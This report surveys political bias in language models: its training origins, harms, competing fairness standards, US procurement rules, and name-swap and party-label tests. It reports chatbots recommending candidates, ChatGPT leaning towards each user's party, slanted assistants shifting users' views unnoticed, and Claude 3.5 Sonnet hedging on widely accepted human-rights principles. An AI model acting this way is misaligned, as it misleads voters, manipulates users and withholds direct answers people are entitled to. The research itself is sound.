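# Reducing political bias in language models: what replacing politicians' names can and cannot do

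## What political bias in a language model is, and where it does harm

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and picking one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and newsrooms, companies and researchers also use them to sort articles, flag abusive comments and label thousands of sentences for a study. Political bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how it treats people, parties or views according to their politics, when the task gives no reason for that difference. A model can accurately describe two tax plans differently because the plans differ, but if it grades the same sentence differently depending on which party leader the sentence mentions, that is usually bias.

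### Where the associations come from

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into probabilities for the next word. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model over a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If a senator's name appears mostly near "scandal" and "resign", this process makes such words more probable around that name. The weights then encode the association, even though no step in training specifies who the senator is. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples or rewards, turning a program that continues web pages into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

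*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process for stereotypes about gender, race, religion and similar traits, using more than 780 snapshots saved during the models' training. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, stereotyping rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining. The model also favoured a stereotype more strongly when the words associated in it appeared together more often in the training text, and the overall pattern mostly remained after fine-tuning. The study did not cover parties or politicians, but the same mechanism probably applies to politicians' names, since they also appear alongside other words in the training text.

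Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, but among those, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the fine-tuning data, which they could examine for one model, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3. They then compared the balance of support and opposition in the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The two correlated at 0.88 on average, and for the model with complete data, the correlation was already about 0.91 before fine-tuning. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, and the team did not alter the training data to test whether the answers would change.

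Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, had done that experiment two years earlier, on a smaller scale. They continued pretraining four versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, each on a different kind of partisan text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned all four on identical data to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one hate-speech test, the four had nearly the same overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8%, but made different errors. Left-trained versions did a point or two better on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and right-trained versions did better on hate speech against white people. In one pair of misinformation examples, both left-trained versions caught a false claim by Donald Trump and missed one by Bernie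 Sanders, while both right-trained versions did the reverse. The models are old now, but the study traced the whole path from slanted text to a slanted model to unequal errors in an ordinary task.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, present evidence that political bias starts in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. They asked seven models, before and after fine-tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and six of the seven model families had shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. They concede that a multiple-choice question may not reveal a preference that an untuned model already has.

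In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured models' perplexity on speeches from different parties rather than asking the models questions. Perplexity is roughly how badly a model predicts a given text, and the scores before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.99. These results are compatible, because pretraining seems to supply the associations and fine-tuning strongly influences which of them appear when somebody asks for a verdict.

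Most organisations that use a language model did not train it at either stage. They send text to a developer's servers through a programming interface (an API) and receive text back. These operators can edit the input, for instance by removing a name, and write the instructions that go with it, but they cannot change the weights. Only the developer, or someone running a model whose weights are free to download, can do that.

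### Three things people call political bias

Much of the early research concerned the opinions a model states. Researchers gave models questionnaires made for people, such as the Political Compass, a web test with 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and plotted the answers. Most of these studies placed chat models on the left. However, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that a model's stance shifts towards the user's when the user reveals theirs through wording or a declared ideology, so a questionnaire shows only how the model answers in one of many possible conversations.

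A model can also show bias in its tone, by writing more warmly, more critically or with more reservations about one side than the other when someone asks for an essay or a profile. Such requests are closer to what people use chatbots for, but tone is hard to score. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, object that researchers often use another language model to do the scoring, which has leanings of its own.

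The researchers instead looked at how a model treats named people during a routine task. They chose target-oriented sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative towards one named person or thing in it. The target has to be specified because a sentence can praise one person while blaming another. Their example is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." Most readers would call this positive towards X, on balance, without needing to know who X is. If the model answers "positive" when X is replaced with the name of a centre-left prime minister but "neutral" when it is replaced with the name of a far-right party leader, the name alone has made the difference.

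Elbouanani and colleagues put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and tested seven models in six languages. In every combination of model and language, the label a model gave a sentence depended to some degree on the name. On average, left-wing and centrist politicians received more favourable labels than far-right ones. Politicians with similar politics also received similar labels. On a measure where 1 means an identical pattern, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.9, and the European socialists Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz scored 0.92. Some of that similarity arises because every name was put into the same sentences. But the politicians also formed two visible groups, which the researchers cautiously interpreted as figures from liberal democracies and figures with authoritarian leanings. The models evidently use their associations with a name even when they are not asked about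 the person.

A model can show one of these kinds of bias without the others. It might decline every question on the Political Compass and still grade the sentence about X differently for different politicians. From here on, this report is mainly about that unequal treatment of named people. It is a fairness problem in the traditional sense, since two people described in the same words get different results because of who they are. Anyone can check for it by changing the name and running the sentence again, without having to settle where the political centre lies. Sometimes a name carries information that should change the answer, and fairness criteria differ on what to do then.

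### Who bears the cost

One wrong label hardly matters, but a biased model does harm when it labels many texts, because random errors tend to cancel out while errors that depend on a person's politics add up. Suppose two politicians receive identical coverage, 10,000 sentences each, and a model wrongly marks an extra 3% of one politician's sentences as negative. The model's errors would then make that politician's coverage appear to contain 300 more negative sentences than the other's.

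Media monitoring consists of counts like that one. Campaign teams, press offices and academics use them to report which politicians get favourable coverage, and from which outlets. Biased labels harm a politician when they make that politician's coverage look worse than it was, or a rival's look better. They also harm the newspaper that is then accused of hostility.

The harm is more immediate in moderation, where a label can decide whether a post stays up. A biased classifier may cause one person's post to be removed while an equivalent post about the other side stays up. It may also be worse at detecting abuse of some groups, as Feng and colleagues found, so people in those groups continue to receive abuse.

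Political bias can also affect researchers who use language models to label their data. In their study of training data, Ceron and colleagues used models to sort documents by political leaning and tested their classifier against human labels on news articles. It recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they warn that they may have undercounted left-leaning text. A team that skipped this check would have misled its readers by reporting the classifier's slant as a fact about the world.

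A loss of quality is harder to spot in summaries and translations because the reader rarely has the original. Lerner and Yvon ranked party families by how well models predicted their manifestos, on a scale from 0 to 4, with every family scoring 2 if treated equally. Across ten models, social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. In a separate set of European Parliament speeches, the parties whose words the models predicted badly also tended to get worse translations. Unusual vocabulary could cause this without any hostility in the training text. Whatever the cause, the party's voters and anyone abroad trying to follow the debate get a poorer version of the speech.

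Chat assistants expose the general public to the problem. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is asked. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

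In an audit by the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked election questions through their own accounts. Two AI judges found an endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit also found that when ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, its answers leaned towards that user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasised. The figures are preliminary and the effect is small. But users have no way of knowing that a neighbour with different politics got a different account of the same race, and tests through the programming interface would miss this lean because the chat product adds its own memory, tools and instructions.

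### Whether a slanted model moves its users

The best recent experiment is by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. They randomly assigned participants to read either Wikipedia summaries or summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were in its default style or had a liberal or conservative framing that the researchers induced. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

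| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The step from 3.47 to 3.57 is the most interesting because nobody had asked for a slant. The default summaries had a small effect overall (0.14 standard deviations), but no significant effect in any group when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The test also covered only two events and one model, which has since been superseded. It is decent evidence that a default slant can shift average opinion slightly, though it is weak evidence about whose opinion shifts.

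Deliberate slants have larger effects. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, and then divide a city budget. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by 5.7% on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5%. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6%. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass statements. It still moved members of both parties in the liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, so a model that usually withholds its opinions can evidently still influence people's views.

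People often don't notice that a biased model is influencing them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some of them with slanted autocomplete suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the views of those who received suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, even when they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those with AI help called it "reasonable and balanced".

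Suspicion of bias also does harm, because it makes a model less able to correct misconceptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a conversation with a model reduced people's agreement with a misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers first warned people in strong terms that the model was biased against their party, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28% smaller.

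## Deciding when a name should change the answer

Before anyone can reduce political bias, they have to decide what an unbiased model would do. Fairness researchers have proposed many standards, four of which suit a model that handles politicians' names. A correction can satisfy one of these and violate another, so researchers should choose a standard before they measure anything.

### Four standards of fair treatment

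Counterfactual fairness requires the output to stay the same when only a person's identity changes. Write f(s, n) for the label a model gives to sentence s when it contains the name n. The model then has to satisfy

f(s, n) = f(s, m) for any two names n and m.

The name-swap test checks this directly: a tester runs the same text many times with only the name changed and compares the answers. (Inconsistency, the score that Elbouanani and colleagues use, measures how far a model departs from the rule.) The term comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who stated a more general condition:

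P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual group, x is everything else known about them, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the system would have made if the same person had belonged to group a′. In this version, changing the group also changes whatever the group causes. A politician who had joined another party would have given different speeches and perhaps held different offices. The name-swap test leaves out these effects because it changes only the name. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying a counterfactual standard must first choose which alternative worlds to compare. The name-swap test uses about the simplest alternative.

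A tester can instead ask for equal average outputs across political groups, which the literature calls demographic parity or statistical parity:

P(Ŷ = positive | left) = P(Ŷ = positive | right)

This needs no human labels, but it gives the wrong result when the texts really differ. If one party is in a corruption scandal, an accurate classifier will find more negative sentences about it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) also showed that a system can satisfy parity and still treat individuals unfairly, for instance by giving the favourable outcome to the wrong members of a group.

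Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, disagreed because demographic parity compares groups, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to one individual, which cannot be determined from group figures. The two standards clearly differ for name swaps, because the test only compares versions of the same sentence with different names.

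Equal error rates bring in a human judgement, Y, of what each sentence expresses:

P(Ŷ = positive | Y = positive, left) = P(Ŷ = positive | Y = positive, right)

The model should recognise favourable sentences equally often for both sides. Kusner and colleagues list this as equality of opportunity, and a stricter version also requires equal false positive rates. Both versions are only as reliable as the human labels. Kusner and colleagues give the example of predicting crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model that matches the records equally well for every group still reproduces the patrol pattern.

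To test text that a model writes, testers use paired prompts, which are identical except that one concerns the left and the other concerns the right. They then check whether the two answers get about the same score. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad version called uniform neutrality, under which a model should express about the same sentiment when asked how it feels about Trump as when asked about Obama. Two good answers will still differ in content because the two men did different things, so someone has to choose what to score, such as tone or willingness to help.

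The standards for classifiers conflict, as this invented example shows. Suppose 100 sentences are about Party A and 100 are about Party B, and human readers judge 60 of the sentences about A and 40 of those about B to be positive.

| Classifier | Positive labels (A, B) | Positive sentences it finds (A, B) | Name swap changes labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names, but struggles with the vocabulary in B's coverage | 54, 28 | 90%, 70% | No |
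| Adjusted by party until the totals match | 50, 50 | 83%, 100% | Yes |
| Uses the name to settle unclear sentences | 58, 42 | 90%, 90% | Yes |

The classifier that ignores names is counterfactually fair, but it misses B's positive sentences at three times the rate it misses A's. The adjusted classifier has equal averages, but only because it misses 10 of A's positive sentences and wrongly labels 10 of B's sentences as positive. The classifier that uses names is equally accurate for both parties but fails the name-swap test. Even a classifier that matched the human readers perfectly would fail the equal-averages standard, since its averages would be 60 for A and 40 for B.

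A model with fewer negative associations about a group does not necessarily work better for that group. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) give a thought experiment in which southerners use "northern" as an insult. If a developer makes the word neutral in the model, the model misreads southerners' complaints. It also handles northerners' texts no better, because northerners don't use the word that way. The team then compared standard measures of biased associations and of equal performance across groups on widely used language models, with gender as the test case, and found no correlation. So a developer who weakens the associations around politicians' names still has to check separately whether the tool serves each party's supporters equally well.

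### Whether a party label is prejudice or evidence

Counterfactual fairness rules out any use of the name, which is too strict if the name helps a reader understand the sentence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested how models use party labels, which raise the same problem. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013, with the original party names removed. Each statement appeared in five versions, one without a label and four that named the speaker as the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) or the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). For example, the Greens version of "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" began "We Greens stand for".

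Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) then classified each version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each model classified all 1,000 versions ten times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. Compared with no label, the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points and lowered that of "negative" by 10.9. The SPÖ label had a similar but weaker effect, raising "positive" by 6.7 points. The FPÖ label raised "negative" by 17.2 points and lowered "positive" by 15.9. The ÖVP label shifted answers slightly towards "negative", but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the content of each statement.

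The design came from Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), who had given the same statements to ten human coders with randomly assigned party labels. The coders read statements more favourably under the Green label and less favourably under the FPÖ label, the two parties at the extremes, but the two mainstream labels had no detectable effect. The contrast with the models is clear for the SPÖ but weak for the ÖVP, because the models' effect there was small and the human estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

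The models also seem to have reacted more strongly than people did. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed the models the way the human study had analysed its coders, the Green label raised "positive" answers by 45.6 points, against 22 among the human coders. The lower headline figure for the models, 13.9 points, comes from a different statistical analysis and isn't directly comparable with the human result. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the 45.6-point estimate describes a statement of average content, which the models would otherwise mostly have called neutral, so the label had plenty of room to change the answer. Models also answer more consistently than ten different people do, and in this kind of regression less noise makes an effect look larger.

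Every statement appeared with every label, so the label gave no information about who had written it. The models still interpreted identical words differently depending on the label, which is why their behaviour can be called bias. A political scientist using such a model to find out whether the FPÖ had softened its position would get an answer that partly reflected the party's old reputation. Vallejo Vera and Driggers add that researchers cannot realistically inspect a model's assumptions about each party, and that those assumptions may change with the next version.

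But outside an experiment the labels are usually true, and they help readers interpret a statement. A "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different to a Green than to a member of the FPÖ. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found signs that their coders turned to the label when a statement was ambiguous, as a careful reader would. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also call such use of context "not necessarily problematic" as long as the model's assumptions are correct.

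Bayes' rule, the formula for combining background knowledge with new evidence, helps to tell the two apart:

odds after reading = odds from the party alone × strength of the wording

Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a Green statement about immigration is positive and 4 to 1 that an FPÖ statement is negative. If a sentence is so vague that supporters and opponents of immigration would be equally likely to write it, the label should depend on the party alone. If supporters would be 20 times as likely as opponents to write it, the odds of "positive" are 80 to 1 for the Greens and still 5 to 1 for the FPÖ, so both should get the same label. A reader who treats the party as evidence will therefore change the label on vague sentences but rarely on clear ones. A model that also changes its label on clear sentences is giving the party too much weight. The averages from the Austrian experiment mix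 both kinds of sentence, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect was sensible.

The right standard also depends on what the user wants to know. A party's record helps in estimating where it stands on immigration, but it is mostly irrelevant to target-oriented sentiment classification, which labels how a sentence treats the person named in it, since a newspaper can praise an unpopular politician or criticise a popular one. For that task, counterfactual fairness is a good default. The exceptions are sentences whose meaning depends on the person, such as "X governed exactly as promised", which is praise or condemnation depending on what X had promised.

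Equal error rates are a useful second check, but whoever collects the human labels has to decide whether the coders will see the names. In the Austrian data, GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 on statements with the SPÖ label and 0.37 on those with the FPÖ label, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both the coders and the model had reacted to the FPÖ label, so neither's answers can serve as a neutral reference for the other's. A team that wants labels based on the words alone should hide the names from its coders.

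### Why hiding the name can fail

If the name shouldn't count, it can be removed before the model reads the text. Kusner and colleagues define the general idea, fairness through unawareness, as never explicitly using the protected attribute in the decision. But other information can stand in for the missing attribute, which Dwork and colleagues call a redundant encoding. In redlining, for example, a lender who never asks about race refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods, with much the same result as refusing them by race.

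Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show that hiding an attribute can even create unfairness. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, and what remains reflects aggressive driving. In this example, only the model that includes race satisfies counterfactual fairness.

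An office, a home state or a famous scandal in a political text can let the model recognise a politician whose name has been removed. The name-swap test won't detect this if the system replaces every name with the same placeholder. The model then reads identical text whichever name was there, so it passes automatically, however many clues remain.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, which is to state openly which differences matter and then treat similar cases similarly:

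D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives to the possible outcomes for case x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two cases are for the task. The probabilities may differ only as much as the cases do. Counterfactual fairness for names is the special case in which two sentences have distance zero if they differ only in the name. The dispute over party labels is then about d, since someone who considers the party relevant will put the Green and FPÖ versions of a vague statement further apart. The formula does not determine which distance is right. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distances to be public and open to criticism, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set them.

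### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible. Moderate views are also a position, so the political spectrum has no neutral point, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one can completely verify neutrality either, because a developer's intentions are hidden and an answer's consequences are uncertain. They also give technical reasons. People with opinions produce and select the training data, and a model whose answers vary randomly can be balanced on average but slanted in a particular reply.

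The philosopher John Rawls made a related point about states. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and held that no one can achieve all three together. He considered neutral effects unattainable because institutions inevitably influence which views flourish. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues build on this by proposing eight ways to approximate it.

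Four of these approaches apply to single answers. A model can refuse a political question, give related facts without answering, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, and presenting every view can give weak positions more credit than they deserve. Three more approaches apply to a whole system, which can treat all users and topics uniformly, mirror each user's own politics, or publish its known biases. The eighth relies on a market where people can choose among many models with different biases.

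These proposals can contradict each other. For example, the Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT leaned slightly towards each user's own party, which violates uniform treatment but achieves a small degree of mirroring.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues also tested which approach several models took. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the researchers wanted a direct answer. Newer models have replaced all of these. The researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed on only 75% of a small sample. The human rights result still illustrates how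 a model can become so cautious about taking sides that it treats widely accepted principles as open questions.

The impossibility argument is convincing about neutrality in general, but it doesn't show that a model must grade the same sentence differently for two party leaders. Dwork and colleagues observe that some system always satisfies their condition, since treating everybody identically is enough. It is harder to satisfy the condition and remain accurate. Ignoring names is also a political choice that helps some politicians and hurts others, because it also removes the benefit of a good reputation that a politician has earned.

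### What official rules demand

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order and set a March 2026 deadline for them to write two principles into their purchasing policies. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools, and that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies that want more assurance may ask vendors for their bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.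 The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The ban on intentionally encoding judgments probably doesn't cover a negative association with a politician's name that a model learned from news articles during pretraining, because no developer intended it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a stricter contract clause, under which a system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint in its default behaviour, whatever the developer intended. Contractors must test for such bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct at their own expense any material bias the government finds. If they fail to, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

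The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies buy through, has moved in the other direction. Its March 2026 draft clause included both principles, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, objected that most contractors only use a model or build it into their own products, and generally cannot guarantee its neutrality.

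Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version the agency issued in the autumn drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government may still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

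The original principles remain in force elsewhere. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that one day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon sent acquisition leaders a memo reminding them that they must comply with the White House directives and supplying contract templates they can adapt. A company may therefore have to promise neutrality to one department and reasonable efforts at factual accuracy to another. Neither Vought's memo nor the Energy Department's clause sets a limit on how far two paired answers may differ, so a contractor has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

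## Measuring how much a politician's name changes the output

A contractor who has to set a limit on bias first needs a way to measure it numerically. The name-swap test does this for bias in how a model treats named politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues ran the test on a very large scale in 2025, and people designing smaller tests can learn from both their procedure and its mistakes.

### How the test works

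The sentences came from MAD-TSC, a collection of European news sentences with human labels for the sentiment towards one named person. The team chose 450 in which another politician could plausibly take that person's place, with 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative. They wrote a male and a female version of each by hand. For example, the female version of a sentence about Silvio Berlusconi bringing down the government over "his personal affairs" uses "her" instead.

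MAD-TSC already included professional translations into French and Spanish. For Russian, Arabic and Chinese, the team used the translation program DeepL and asked native speakers to check the results. Verbs and adjectives in some of these languages change with a person's gender, so the team put a stand-in name such as John or Mary into each sentence before translating it, then removed the name.

The researchers selected politicians from Wikidata, a free online database, keeping those mentioned most often in a large archive of online news. They gave each politician one of eight alignments based on party: far left, left, centre left, centre, centre right, right, far right, or "big tent" for parties that span the spectrum or don't fit on it. More than a quarter of the frequently mentioned politicians were American, so the researchers limited how many they took from each country and alignment,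 which left 1,319 names.

Seven models then labelled every sentence with every name in six languages. Each model made 450 × 1,319 = 593,550 predictions per language, for a total of nearly 25 million. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and Aya-Expanse-32B from the Canadian company Cohere. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero so that each model gave its most probable label. At a higher temperature, some labels would have changed between runs even with the same name.

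### Turning labels into scores

The inconsistency score averages the entropy of the labels over all m sentences:

IC = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ), where H(Yᵢ) = −Σ p log₂ p

Yᵢ is the collection of labels that the model gave sentence i across all the names, and p is the share of each label in that collection. Entropy measures how mixed the labels are, in bits. Suppose a tester puts 100 names into a sentence, and the model answers "neutral" for 80 of them and "negative" for 20. Then

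H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

If all 100 labels agree, the entropy is zero. An even split between two labels gives 1 bit, and an even split among all three gives the maximum of about 1.58 bits.

Entropy is not proportional to the number of labels that change. To halve it in this example, from 0.72 to 0.36 bits, the number of "negative" labels would have to fall from 20 to about 7, not to 10. Entropy also ignores which labels are involved. A sentence with 80 "positive" and 20 "negative" labels scores 0.72 too, although a change from positive to negative is more serious than a change from neutral to negative.

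Inconsistency also can't show who benefits. Suppose 20 of the 100 politicians are on the far right. Model A gives "negative" to only those 20, while model B gives it to 20 politicians spread evenly across the spectrum.

| | "Negative" labels, far right | "Negative" labels, everyone else | Inconsistency | Directional score, far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0.72 | −0.8 |
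| Model B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0.72 | 0 |

The last column counts a positive label as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, then subtracts the average for all names from the average for the far right:

D(far right) = average score of far-right names − average score of all names

For model A, the difference is −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8. Model A's labels depend on the politics of the person named in the sentence. Model B's labels depend on something else, perhaps how familiar the name is, which makes the model unreliable but not unfair to any political side.

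A tester needs both figures, because the directional score can also miss an effect. If a name raises the label in half the sentences and lowers it in the other half, the changes cancel out and the score is zero. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore had good reason to report average sentiment by alignment alongside inconsistency. They centred those averages on the mean for each model or language, which gives essentially the score in the table.

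### Which politicians the models favoured

The models favored left-wing and centrist politicians over the far right, and generally gave the mainstream right colder labels too. The gap was wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and wider in large models than in small ones. In Arabic, for instance, Llama 3-70B showed a significant penalty for the far right, but Llama 3-8B did not. The larger Qwen model's labels were also more consistent across languages than the smaller one's.

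The researchers suspect that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. The results for Aya suggest that translation can spread those patterns. Aya's training relied heavily on text translated from English and other widely used languages, and the model showed clear political bias in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, where the other models generally showed less.

To check whether these differences could be chance, the team compared each pair of alignments with a Mann–Whitney test. This ranks all the politicians in two groups by their average score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because only the ranks count, a handful of notorious names can't produce a significant result by themselves. The left-to-right pattern had exceptions. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini rated far-right politicians significantly higher than those of the mainstream right, and about the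 same as the centre right. (For this model, the paper prints the same test results for English and Chinese to four decimal places, almost certainly a copying error, so neither set is safe to rely on.)

Among individual politicians, Marine Le Pen scored −0.28, Donald Trump −0.23, and former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern +0.12. If each step between labels counts as 1, Le Pen's score is equivalent to lowering the label by one step on 126 of the 450 sentences. Trump's is equivalent to lowering it by one step on about 104 sentences, and Ardern's to raising it by one step on 54.

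The most negative scores were much further from zero than the most positive ones. Adolf Hitler scored −0.81 and the British far-right politician Nick Griffin −0.36, while one of the highest scores, for the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone, was only +0.14. Joseph Stalin scored −0.34, which shows that the test reflects a person's whole reputation, not just their place on the left–right scale. About half of the inconsistency remained with fictional names, according to *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by CEA-List, the institute where the researchers work. Some of the inconsistency therefore has nothing to do with these reputations.

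### The same motion from a different party

Names also affect tasks other than sentiment classification. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (January 2026), Chen, Burakowski and colleagues asked models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They used only the clauses that call for action, since the rest of a motion often contains persuasive language. Each model first voted on every motion with no party mentioned, then voted on it again once for each party in that parliament, with the prompt attributing the motion to that party.

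The researchers defined an Entity Bias Index for each party x:

EBI(x) = 100% × (1/n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)]

Here n is the number of motions, and R(x, i) is 1 if the model votes for motion i when it is attributed to party x and 0 if the model votes against it. R(–, i) is the vote on the same motion when no party is named. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named, and 450 when they are attributed to the PVV, the Dutch far-right party, the PVV's index is −15%.

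The index is a net figure, so it would be −15% whether 150 votes changed from "for" to "against" or 200 did and 50 changed the other way. Chen and colleagues chart the positive and negative shifts separately, which helps distinguish these cases. For example, the Spanish model Aguila-7B shows both a small positive shift and a moderate negative one for most of the same parties.

The negative shifts followed ideology closely. Most models supported a motion less often when it came from a right-wing party, including the VVD, SGP, PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. The positive shifts were smaller and less regular. Support rose somewhat for motions from Dutch left and centre-left parties, especially with Llama 2-7B, but that model also favoured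 BBB, an agrarian populist party.

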